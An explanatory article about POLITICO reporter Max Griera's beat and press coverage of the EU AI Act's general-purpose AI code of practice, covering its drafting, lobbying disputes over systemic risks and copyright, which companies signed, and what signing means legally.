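# Max Griera and press coverage of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice and AI Office

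## Max Griera's reporting and the rules it touches

Max Griera covers the European Parliament for POLITICO Europe, the European branch of the American news organisation. POLITICO hired him in July 2024, according to Roush's *Politico Europe hires Griera as EU reporter* (2024), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. He came from Euractiv, an EU policy news outlet, where he wrote about EU politics and institutions. He also wrote stories for its daily morning newsletter, The Capitals, and coordinated the newsletter's correspondents. He studied EU law and sociology at Maastricht University. He was still covering the Parliament on 16 June 2026, when POLITICO published *EU Parliament chief seeks probe into Russia-friendly lawmaker* (2026), the latest article found under his name.

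The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are close to that beat, because the Parliament helped write them and technology companies lobby its members about them. But web searches found no article by Griera on the code of practice that spells out those rules, on the AI Office that enforces them, on AI lobbying, on the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, or on AI policy in Spain. He may still have written one, since POLITICO keeps much of its technology coverage for paying subscribers and a search could easily miss a short item in one of its newsletters.

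### The rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and it applies in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not have such models in mind when it proposed the law in 2021. POLITICO's Pieter Haeck recounts in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (2025) how the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 upended the drafting and led legislators to add obligations for general-purpose models.

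Those obligations come in two tiers. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this upper tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission may also use other technical criteria, which it may amend, to consider whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Another EU AI Act Milestone* (2025).

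The Act does not detail what makes a risk assessment good or a copyright policy adequate. Article 56 leaves that to codes of practice. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a note from the Parliament's research service, treats the code as the text that details how providers can carry out their duties. Haeck is more critical, writing that legislators had failed to settle some of the hardest questions when they negotiated the Act in early 2024, and that the voluntary code was "effectively a bandage measure". The two accounts are compatible, because technical detail dates quickly and is poorly suited to a statute, and leaving it out also let the negotiators finish.

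Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May and after heavy lobbying. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches the code's three chapters to the two tiers: Transparency and Copyright are for all providers, and Safety and Security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way.

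The AI Office, which supervises these providers, is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission announced it in May 2024 and put Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official, in charge, as Euronews reported at the time.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the law firm King & Spalding noted that the Commission had ruled out any pause. The AI Office could not enforce them or fine companies until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions on General-Purpose AI Models Nears* (2025).

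### What Griera has covered instead

Timing explains part of the gap. Griera left Euractiv when the AI Office was weeks old, and drafting of the code began on 30 September 2024, after his move. Euractiv also had its own technology reporters. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* credits Eliza Gkritsi, Théophane Hartmann and Jacob Wulff Wold with the outlet's stories on the code and the Act's implementation in summer and autumn 2024.

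Griera's own work at Euractiv was about EU institutions. A typical piece is *EU Parliament continues sidelining Irish Gaelic and Maltese languages*, which Cyrus Engerer, a Maltese politician who sat in the Parliament, posted on his website. In 2023 Griera also wrote about spyware and the EU's rules on political advertising. Those were the closest he came to technology regulation at Euractiv, though neither subject concerns general-purpose models.

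At POLITICO, Griera has covered a related subject, influence over the Parliament. In January 2025 he profiled Fidias Panayiotou, a Cypriot YouTuber and member of the European Parliament (MEP), and his links with Elon Musk. In February he worked on a fact-check about the Commission's contracts with non-governmental organisations. In March and May he worked on POLITICO's coverage of a bribery investigation involving Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Huawei stories are the closest he has come to covering technology companies' lobbying of MEPs. Other outlets repeated them widely enough to show what they were based on, but credited POLITICO as a whole, so how much of the reporting was Griera's own is unknown.

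### The letter and the stadium box

The Huawei case became public on 13 March 2025, when Belgian federal prosecutors announced several arrests. Petrequin (2025), in *Belgium arrests suspects in bribery probe involving Huawei and European Parliament*, reported for the Associated Press that Le Soir, a Belgian newspaper, and other media had been investigating the company's lobbyists. The prosecutors alleged that people had taken payments and "excessive gifts", including travel and regular invitations to football matches, in return for promoting private commercial interests. They said the practice had benefited Huawei and had gone on since 2021. About 100 police officers carried out 21 raids in Belgium and Portugal, according to DW, the German broadcaster. POLITICO's stories added details to a case that prosecutors had already opened.

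The March story concerned a letter that eight MEPs sent to three European commissioners early in 2021, objecting to the "politicisation" of 5G, the mobile network technology that Huawei sells, and playing down fears about its security. According to Mobile Europe's *Brussels expands probe into alleged bribery of MEPs and staff by Huawei*, POLITICO and the investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that prosecutors were examining whether Huawei had illegally paid the signatories. heise online's *Brussels corruption affair surrounding Huawei* attributes the letter's link to the case to the Italian newspaper La Repubblica, which had cited an arrest warrant. One of these articles dates the letter to January 2021 and the other to February.

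A warrant is decent evidence of what investigators suspect, but it is no evidence that money reached an MEP. The March reporting therefore established a line of inquiry and left that central question open. Genovese (2025) reported in *MEPs who signed Huawei-linked 5G letter deny payments* that five of the signatories told Euronews they had received nothing from Huawei. By then prosecutors had charged five people, four of them with active corruption, the offence of giving bribes.

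In May, POLITICO reported that the Belgian authorities had bugged Huawei's rented corporate box at the Brussels stadium of the football club RSC Anderlecht, and had listened to one of the company's leading lobbyists in his car. Three unnamed people familiar with the investigation confirmed the bugging, according to Mezha's *Belgium tapped stadium to spy on Huawei lobbying in European Parliament*. MaltaToday's *Anderlecht corporate box at centre of Huawei corruption probe bugged by Belgian police* reports that one person close to the investigation said that, in the recorded conversations, the purpose of the box was to make first contact with politicians and to "grease" them. Two people said the lobbyist invited newly elected MEPs' assistants first and then the MEPs.

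Other parts of the story were better sourced, because they came from named people or an official spokesperson. A spokesperson for the club said that the rent was about €50,000 for the 2024/25 season and that the club would not renew the contract. The club also said it had received no official request from the authorities to help with surveillance. Two MEPs, Daniel Attard of Malta and Nikola Minchev of Bulgaria, confirmed that they had attended matches but said they had not known that Huawei was the host. Attard said his Hungarian parliamentary assistant had invited him to what he thought was a private outing to watch a Hungarian team.

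Belgian prosecutors were asking the Parliament to lift the immunity of four MEPs, including these two. Anastasiia Mohylevets, summarising the POLITICO story for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, added that none of the four had been charged and all denied wrongdoing. She also wrote that in Belgium the police need an MEP's immunity lifted before they can summon the MEP and investigate fully. But MaltaToday's own sources in Brussels said prosecutors normally ask for this only once they have enough evidence to justify questioning someone under caution or even prosecuting.

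The May story gave good grounds for believing that the surveillance took place and that Huawei used the box to meet politicians. Whether anyone sold a vote or a signature was for the courts to decide. Retellings of the story conflict on who planted the bugs. MaltaToday says the police did, while Mohylevets and Mezha say it was intelligence agencies.

None of this bears directly on AI, and it would be wrong to interpret the lobbying over the code in light of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, campaigners complained in 2025 that the big technology companies had privileged access to the drafting. That complaint is about fairness in a legal process, not bribery.

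### Who covered the code for POLITICO

Pieter Haeck is the reporter whose name recurs on POLITICO's coverage of the code. He describes himself on his social media profile as a senior technology reporter, and in the spring of 2025 he was posting his stories on the code as they appeared. In one, he reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a letter about the code from the US Mission to the EU, the American government's office in Brussels. He credited Bloomberg with breaking the news. In a later post, he said POLITICO had obtained the full letter, and he offered it to subscribers.

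There is no good reason to doubt that Haeck also wrote the explainer on the missed deadline of 2 May, and no sign that Griera contributed to it. The freely available copy is a repost on a personal blog, dated 6 May 2025, with the line "By Pieter Haeck" under the headline. A blog repost is weak evidence of who wrote an article, but this one relies on the same American letter, which it describes as obtained by POLITICO, and that fits what Haeck was posting at the time.

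The explainer relies on different evidence from the Huawei stories. It quotes nobody anonymously, and apart from the letter, nearly everything in it comes from named people: a policy manager at CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies; the head of policy at European Digital Rights, a campaign group; a Commission spokesperson; and Brando Benifei, the Italian MEP who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The parties to a public drafting process want their positions in print, whereas people close to a criminal investigation usually aren't allowed to talk at all. A reader can therefore check most of Haeck's account against what those organisations have said elsewhere, while the stadium story depends much more on trust in POLITICO and its sources.

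Haeck's byline continues into 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from the spring of that year, credits him with three POLITICO stories:

- Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments failed to agree on a delay to part of the AI Act, mainly because of a dispute over machinery and medical devices. (They reached a deal later in the year, which became the Digital Omnibus on AI.)
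- The Parliament's internal market committee invited the American developer Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos, a model that the company had held back for fear that it could exploit software vulnerabilities. Haeck worked from a draft agenda, on which Sioli also appeared as an invited speaker.
- Anthropic briefed the Commission on what Mythos could do in cyberattacks. Haeck wrote this one with Kathryn Carlson, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed the briefing on the record.

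The first two are stories about the Parliament as much as about AI. A Parliament correspondent would ordinarily cover a committee hearing, but Haeck, POLITICO's technology reporter, wrote this one up. He had already covered a Parliament story in the spring of 2025, when he reported that 62 MEPs had put questions to the Commission about Hungary's possible use of facial recognition at a Pride march. That story was an exclusive for Morning Tech, POLITICO's technology newsletter. POLITICO seems to divide this work by subject, so a story about AI goes to the technology desk even when it happens in the Parliament. If so, that would explain why Griera's name is absent from the coverage, and we can't infer from its absence how interested he is in the rules or what he thinks of them.

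In the summer of 2024, Morning Tech published a letter in which seven MEPs, including Benifei, urged the AI Office to let civil society take part in drafting the code. The EU AI Act Newsletter mentioned the item on 8 July 2024 and noted that it was behind a paywall, but did not name a reporter. The reporter is unknown but is unlikely to be Griera, because Talking Biz News announced his appointment a week later.

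## How the code was drafted and who tried to change it

The AI Office let civil society take part in the drafting, as the seven MEPs had asked, but the terms of participation became a separate grievance. The thirteen experts who wrote the code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, led four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opening consultation drew 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft 354 and a survey on the second 336.

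The first draft came out in November 2024 and the second in December. The third, due in the week of 17 February 2025, appeared on 11 March, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported, and participants had until 30 March to respond. The final text missed its 2 May deadline. The AI Office said it needed to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a notice from STM, an association of academic publishers. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* pointed instead to many criticisms and an intense lobbying campaign. The final text came out on 10 July. The European Commission and the AI Board, where national governments sit, then confirmed that it was an adequate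 way to show compliance with the Act.

Political priorities had shifted towards simpler regulation since legislators agreed the Act. The Commission's April 2025 plan to make Europe a leading AI continent included cutting red tape and simplifying rules, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). This made it awkward to publish a code that added detail to a new law around the same time.

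### What the companies, Washington and the rightsholders wanted

Model providers objected that the code was burdensome and that it asked for things the Act did not. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta, which later refused to sign the code, called it "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Google and Microsoft complained in papers to national governments that the requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". These quotations come from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The objection that the code went beyond the Act is stronger, because a voluntary code cannot add duties to a statute.

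The industry also felt outnumbered. The trade association CCIA said model providers were "the primary subjects of the code" but made up only 5 per cent of the groups involved. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as led by "members of civil society" and warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The industry's tone softened with the third draft, but the complaints continued. Twelve European digital associations called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and still found the reporting too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

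The US government sided with the companies in April, when its Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that they should not adopt the code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex. The Mission argued that "several elements in the code are not found in" the Act and called the code "excessively burdensome", a phrase that Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* quoted from Bloomberg.

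So the American government was making the same argument as the companies, with a government's influence behind it. It is less clear whether it also changed the companies' behaviour. An AI Office official said in May that the companies' attitude to the code seemed the same as before the change of administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*), though an official in that position had reason to sound calm.

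Rightsholders thought the third draft already gave AI companies too much. In *From bad to worse*, CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, called it "fundamentally imbalanced" and predicted that AI companies would go on scraping and reusing journalists' work without licences. EANA, the news agencies' alliance, objected to weak measures against piracy sites, the loss of a clear duty to publish copyright policies, and reliance on robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may not fetch from a website. STM reported that Spain and other governments wanted a comprehensive revision.

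The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April. It cited "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*.

### Which risks a provider has to assess

The sharpest dispute was about the list of systemic risks. Under the first draft, providers were to treat large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks (Fortune, 2025). The second draft no longer named disinformation but kept discrimination, along with "large-scale manipulation with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values".

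The March draft cut the compulsory list to four types of risk: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. Risks to privacy, non-discrimination, democratic processes and the environment moved to a list "for potential consideration", as did the risk of child sexual abuse material. In notes to the draft, the chairs said they had narrowed the compulsory list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote that some of the remaining risks were serious, but that other parts of the Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection and online platform rules, dealt with them better.

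On 25 March eight people who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. They wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025) that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", meaning the deal between the Parliament, the governments and the Commission. Five were sitting MEPs, two were former MEPs, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, was a former Spanish minister who had negotiated for the governments. Eunews (2025) reported the letter as the concern of four parliamentary groups, which is more than the signatures show.

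The negotiators said the drafters had confused the Act's test for which models carry systemic risk with the list of risks that providers must address. In their reading, a model meets the test through either its capabilities or its size and reach. Its provider must then deal with any systemic risk it poses, including risks to "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Citing the EU's Court of Justice, the negotiators added that only legislators may set the essential rules of a law, and they asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

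The letter is persuasive about the negotiators' intent, and a recital in the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, does mention discrimination and disinformation. The letter is less persuasive about the definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the Act begins by calling it a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and the negotiators did not quote those words, on which the drafters had based their shorter list. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, disputes the drafters' reading directly, arguing that it excludes risks the Act had already recognised.

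The March draft said signatories "shall additionally select" any other foreseeable systemic risk that was specific to high-impact capabilities, so the negotiators were wrong to call these other risks "entirely voluntary". Their reading was understandable, though, because the chairs' notes described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

In 5Rights Foundation's letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), sixteen signatories pointed out that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had chosen. They answered the chairs' point about other laws by saying that the way a company trains and fine-tunes a model can itself create risks to rights, before any other business builds a product on it. They also reported that all but one of the company safety frameworks cited in support of the draft failed to address human rights and child abuse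 material meaningfully. They attributed the change to the chairs being "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final safety chapter, keeps the same four compulsory risks. Signatories now also have to list other possible systemic risks, analyse them and decide which ones the model poses. The appendix, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The phrase "for potential consideration" no longer appears.

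The negotiators and civil society therefore won a requirement that companies consider the risks they cared about most, but not that companies act on them. The appendix still lists being "specific to high-impact capabilities" as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, so a company could put discrimination on its list, conclude that much weaker models discriminate too, and do nothing further about it. The company would have to go through that reasoning, and it must report its risk process to the AI Office, but it makes the first judgement itself.

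The final chapter also lets providers describe their precautions in less detail. The March draft called for technical measures to be set out "to the greatest level of detail possible", while the final text calls for "a high-level description".

Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the March letter, and Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, welcomed the code as a "compromise" and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* adds that the two acknowledged that the drafters had faced lobbying and geopolitical pressure but thought they had still struck a balance.

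### Crawling, opt-outs and complaints

EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. The code's copyright chapter covers how companies find and respect those opt-outs. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. Technology companies and writers each claimed that the burden of proof was falling on them. Google and Microsoft said the second draft would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law", while Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained that authors had to prove a company had used their books.

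The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) is firmer than the March draft on most of these points.

| Subject | March draft | Final text | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | "make reasonable efforts to exclude" them from crawling | "exclude" them | Rightsholders |
| Opt-outs by means other than robots.txt | "make best efforts to identify and comply" | "identify and comply" | Rightsholders |
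| Complaints | A company may refuse those that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | A company will act "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time", with narrow exceptions | Rightsholders |
| Output that infringes copyright | "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" | Rightsholders |
| Data that others have crawled | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No such measure | Model providers |
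| Publishing a summary of the copyright policy | "encouraged" | "encouraged" | Neither side |

In *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice*, the law firm William Fry also reads the piracy clause as a real tightening. But a company must avoid a site only if a court or public authority in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognises it as a persistent infringer on a commercial scale, so the clause doesn't cover a new pirate site until that happens.

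The stronger wording on opt-outs depends on a similar condition. An alternative to robots.txt counts only if a standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. Until such a protocol exists, rightsholders have only robots.txt, and EANA complained about this. News agencies sell their reports to other businesses, so much of their work presumably appears on websites whose robots.txt files they do not control.

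The loss of a measure on data crawled by others may matter more than the gains. The second draft had asked for "copyright due diligence" on such data, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The March draft asked only for reasonable efforts to find out how the supplier's crawler had behaved. The final text dropped that too and states only that copyright law still applies to such material. The campaigners had also relayed a warning from the non-profit Open Future that the March draft did not cover some practices, including downloading pirated books. The final chapter does not clearly cover them either, since its measures on lawful access and opt-outs concern web crawling. Courts can still deal with such cases, because following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

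### Did privileged access change the text?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code. They based this on leaked or confidential lobby papers, a private complaint from the European Writers' Council, and interviews with people involved in the process, some of them anonymous. The named interviewees came mostly from groups that wanted a stricter code.

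The main finding is that the chairs held dedicated workshops for model providers. The campaigners counted fifteen US companies on a reported list of those invited, nearly half the total. Around 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

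Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity "through the same channels", according to Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His second claim is hard to accept, because the draft that the European Commission published in March lists "Provider workshops led by Chairs and Vice-Chairs" among the key features of the process. There was a case for these workshops, since providers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. But that is a reason to give providers unequal access, and Regnier denied that they had it.

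Influence on the text is harder to establish. The best evidence concerns discrimination. In two papers sent to national governments, Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list, and it moved there in the March draft. However, the papers do not show what anyone said in a workshop, and the companies could have made the same request in the written survey, which was open to every participant. The chairs also gave a legal reason for the change, which has some support in the Act.

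The campaigners also wrongly write that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model was replaced during drafting by a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The March draft required companies to make those efforts and also to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, with an exception for open-source models.

In March, the chairs also removed performance indicators and a fixed six-monthly re-evaluation, and narrowed the duty to publish safety documents. But they required companies to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12. After March, the text moved towards the companies' critics on several points, and some of those critics also had good access. Benifei told Fortune that he and other negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent their letter.

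The companies' main leverage was probably their freedom not to sign, which equal seats in every meeting would not have changed. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the big providers' signatures, so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign".

The campaigners also raised concerns about three consultants that supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several US providers, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. According to the campaigners' sources, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. They could therefore have tilted the material, but the investigation offers no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners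 that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

On 30 June, ten days before publication, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a new complaint about access. They alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the closing stage. In that stage, the measure on other people's crawled data was dropped and the wording on piracy and complaints became firmer. The closing stage is harder to check than the earlier rounds because the March draft came with notes on what the chairs had changed and why, and the final copyright chapter has none.

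## Which companies signed the code, and what signing changes

Most of the large American and European developers signed, including some that had attacked the drafts. The day after the code was published, Google was undecided and OpenAI was still examining the text, Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Both were among the 26 companies on the first list of signatories, which Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August. The table shows the position of the main model providers on the European Commission's list as of 9 September 2026.

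| Position | Main model providers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Announced that it would not sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Another eleven companies have signed in full, most of them small or specialised. A commentary by the law firm Kennedys wrongly lists Google among the companies that did not sign.

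xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, counts as a signatory for systemic risk and as a non-signatory for everything else. It must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

The position of the Chinese developers is less clear than Meta's. The Commission names only the signatories that agree to be listed, so a missing name is strong but not conclusive evidence that a company hasn't signed. Whether or not they sign, the Act binds these developers if they place models on the EU market. They may also have less to gain from the code's transparency chapter, because Article 53(2) exempts providers from the two documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless the model carries systemic risk. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released many models openly. The exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or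 the summary of training data.

The list has also shrunk, from 28 full signatories in an earlier version to 21 by 1 August 2026. Eight signatories were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight is a major developer, and the Commission does not explain on its page why they were removed. They may have withdrawn, which a signatory can do at any time, or the Commission may have decided that some of them did not make general-purpose models. xAI and Meta did not change their positions.

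### What a signature does in law

Signing the code changes only how a provider shows that it has met the Act's duties, which apply whether or not it signs. The company sends the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to commit it. This signals its "intent to adhere", in the words of the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission then focuses its supervision on whether the company is following the code.

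A company that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the code's. The office may also send the company more requests for information and for access to its models for testing, because it will know less about how the company complies. A signatory that opts out of a chapter, as xAI did with two, loses the benefit of the code for that chapter.

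The gap analysis makes the code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Meta may choose different methods, but the Commission expects it to explain the difference. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) conclude that the code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act.

Signing may also reduce a fine, because under its July 2025 guidelines the European Commission (2025) may treat commitments that a company has carried out in line with the code as a mitigating factor. Companies could refuse to sign, as Meta did, and the guidelines set no penalty for refusing. The US administration's accusation that the Commission forced American companies to sign, which Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, is therefore too strong. But the extra requests for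 information and model access are a real burden on companies that refuse, and the Commission announced them two weeks before it published the first list of signatories.

Signatories also meet regularly with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 signatories and the office discussed how to carry out particular safety and copyright measures. Companies outside the taskforce presumably have less say in how the AI Office interprets the code.

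### What it does not give

Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to treat it as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. Article 53(4), in the European Commission's *Article 53*, reserves that presumption for companies that comply with harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Article 55* has the same rule for models with systemic risk. The code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could follow every measure and still breach the Act.

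Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. If the text changes, the office will invite signatories to sign again.

The Commission promises signatories more legal certainty than they would have by other routes, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, advises that the code "does not provide legal certainty". Both can be right, since signing could increase certainty without guaranteeing it. The promise of lighter supervision is also fairly weak, because it comes from guidelines that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes as not legally binding. In practice, a signatory's best protection may be that the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for following a code it has itself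 declared adequate.

Signatories had another benefit, which has now expired. The European Commission said that until enforcement began, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Two days before that period ended, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code.

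### The companies' reasons, and Meta's objection

The argument that signing means less paperwork and more certainty comes mainly from the Commission. OpenAI presented the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign. He said it wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry. In the same interview, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Smith added that Microsoft still needed to read the documents, so its inclination to sign can't have depended much on the details. Good relations with the regulator seem to have mattered at least as much.

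Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025). He also said that it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but did not specify which. CCIA, to which Meta belongs, objected somewhat more specifically to copyright measures "outside the [AI] Act's remit". Two other CCIA members, Amazon and Google, still signed. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, thought the final text fit the Act's scope better than earlier drafts had.

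The Commission responds that the code "does not impose obligations" and neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones. That is legally correct, but determining whether the code's measures go further than the Act requires comparing the two texts.

Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to respect opt-outs, so the code's measures on opt-outs have a clear basis in the Act. The article does not mention avoiding piracy sites or limiting output that infringes copyright, though both are reasonable things to include in such a policy. Nor does it mention a contact point for complaints, which the code includes. Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories keep old versions of their documentation for ten years and answer requests from companies building on their models within 14 days, time limits that Article 53 does not set. But these are modest additions to existing duties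 and hardly go "far beyond" the Act.

Meta has a better case on safety. The duties in *Article 55* are brief and general, such as the one to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, is far more detailed. Signatories commit, among other things, to:

- estimate when their future models will reach the next level of risk
- give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, with some exceptions
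- make named levels of management responsible for systemic risk and promote a "healthy risk culture"
- tell the AI Office how they intend to develop the model over the next six months
- hold back or withdraw a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

None of these is explicit in Article 55. But the duty to assess and mitigate risks is broad and covers a model's development as well as its use. A company could hardly carry it out without putting someone in charge and looking ahead to its next model, and the duty to mitigate would mean little if the company could release a model regardless of what its assessment found. Free access for outside evaluators and the material on company culture are harder to derive from the article.

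Kaplan was right that the code contains measures that are not in the Act, but "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, since nearly all of them are ways of carrying out duties the Act imposes. His point about uncertainty is weaker. Neither signing nor refusing gives a company a presumption of conformity, and a company that refuses must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. By refusing, Meta gained the freedom to choose its methods and to argue from the words of the Act alone.

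### One model, with and without a signature

Suppose a company training its first model with systemic risk notifies the Commission on Monday 4 January 2027 and releases the model in the EU on Monday 1 March. The dates in the table follow from the deadlines in the safety chapter, the Act and the Commission's guidelines.

| Step | Has signed the safety chapter | Has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Within two weeks of knowing that it meets or will meet the Act's threshold | The same |
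| Explain how the company manages risk | Confirm a Safety and Security Framework by 1 February and give the AI Office unredacted access by 8 February | Report its own measures and explain why they are adequate, for instance with a gap analysis; no fixed date |
| Report on the model | Submit a Model Report by 1 March, or by 22 March if the AI Office accepts an interim report first | No set form or date, but the AI Office may ask for information and access |
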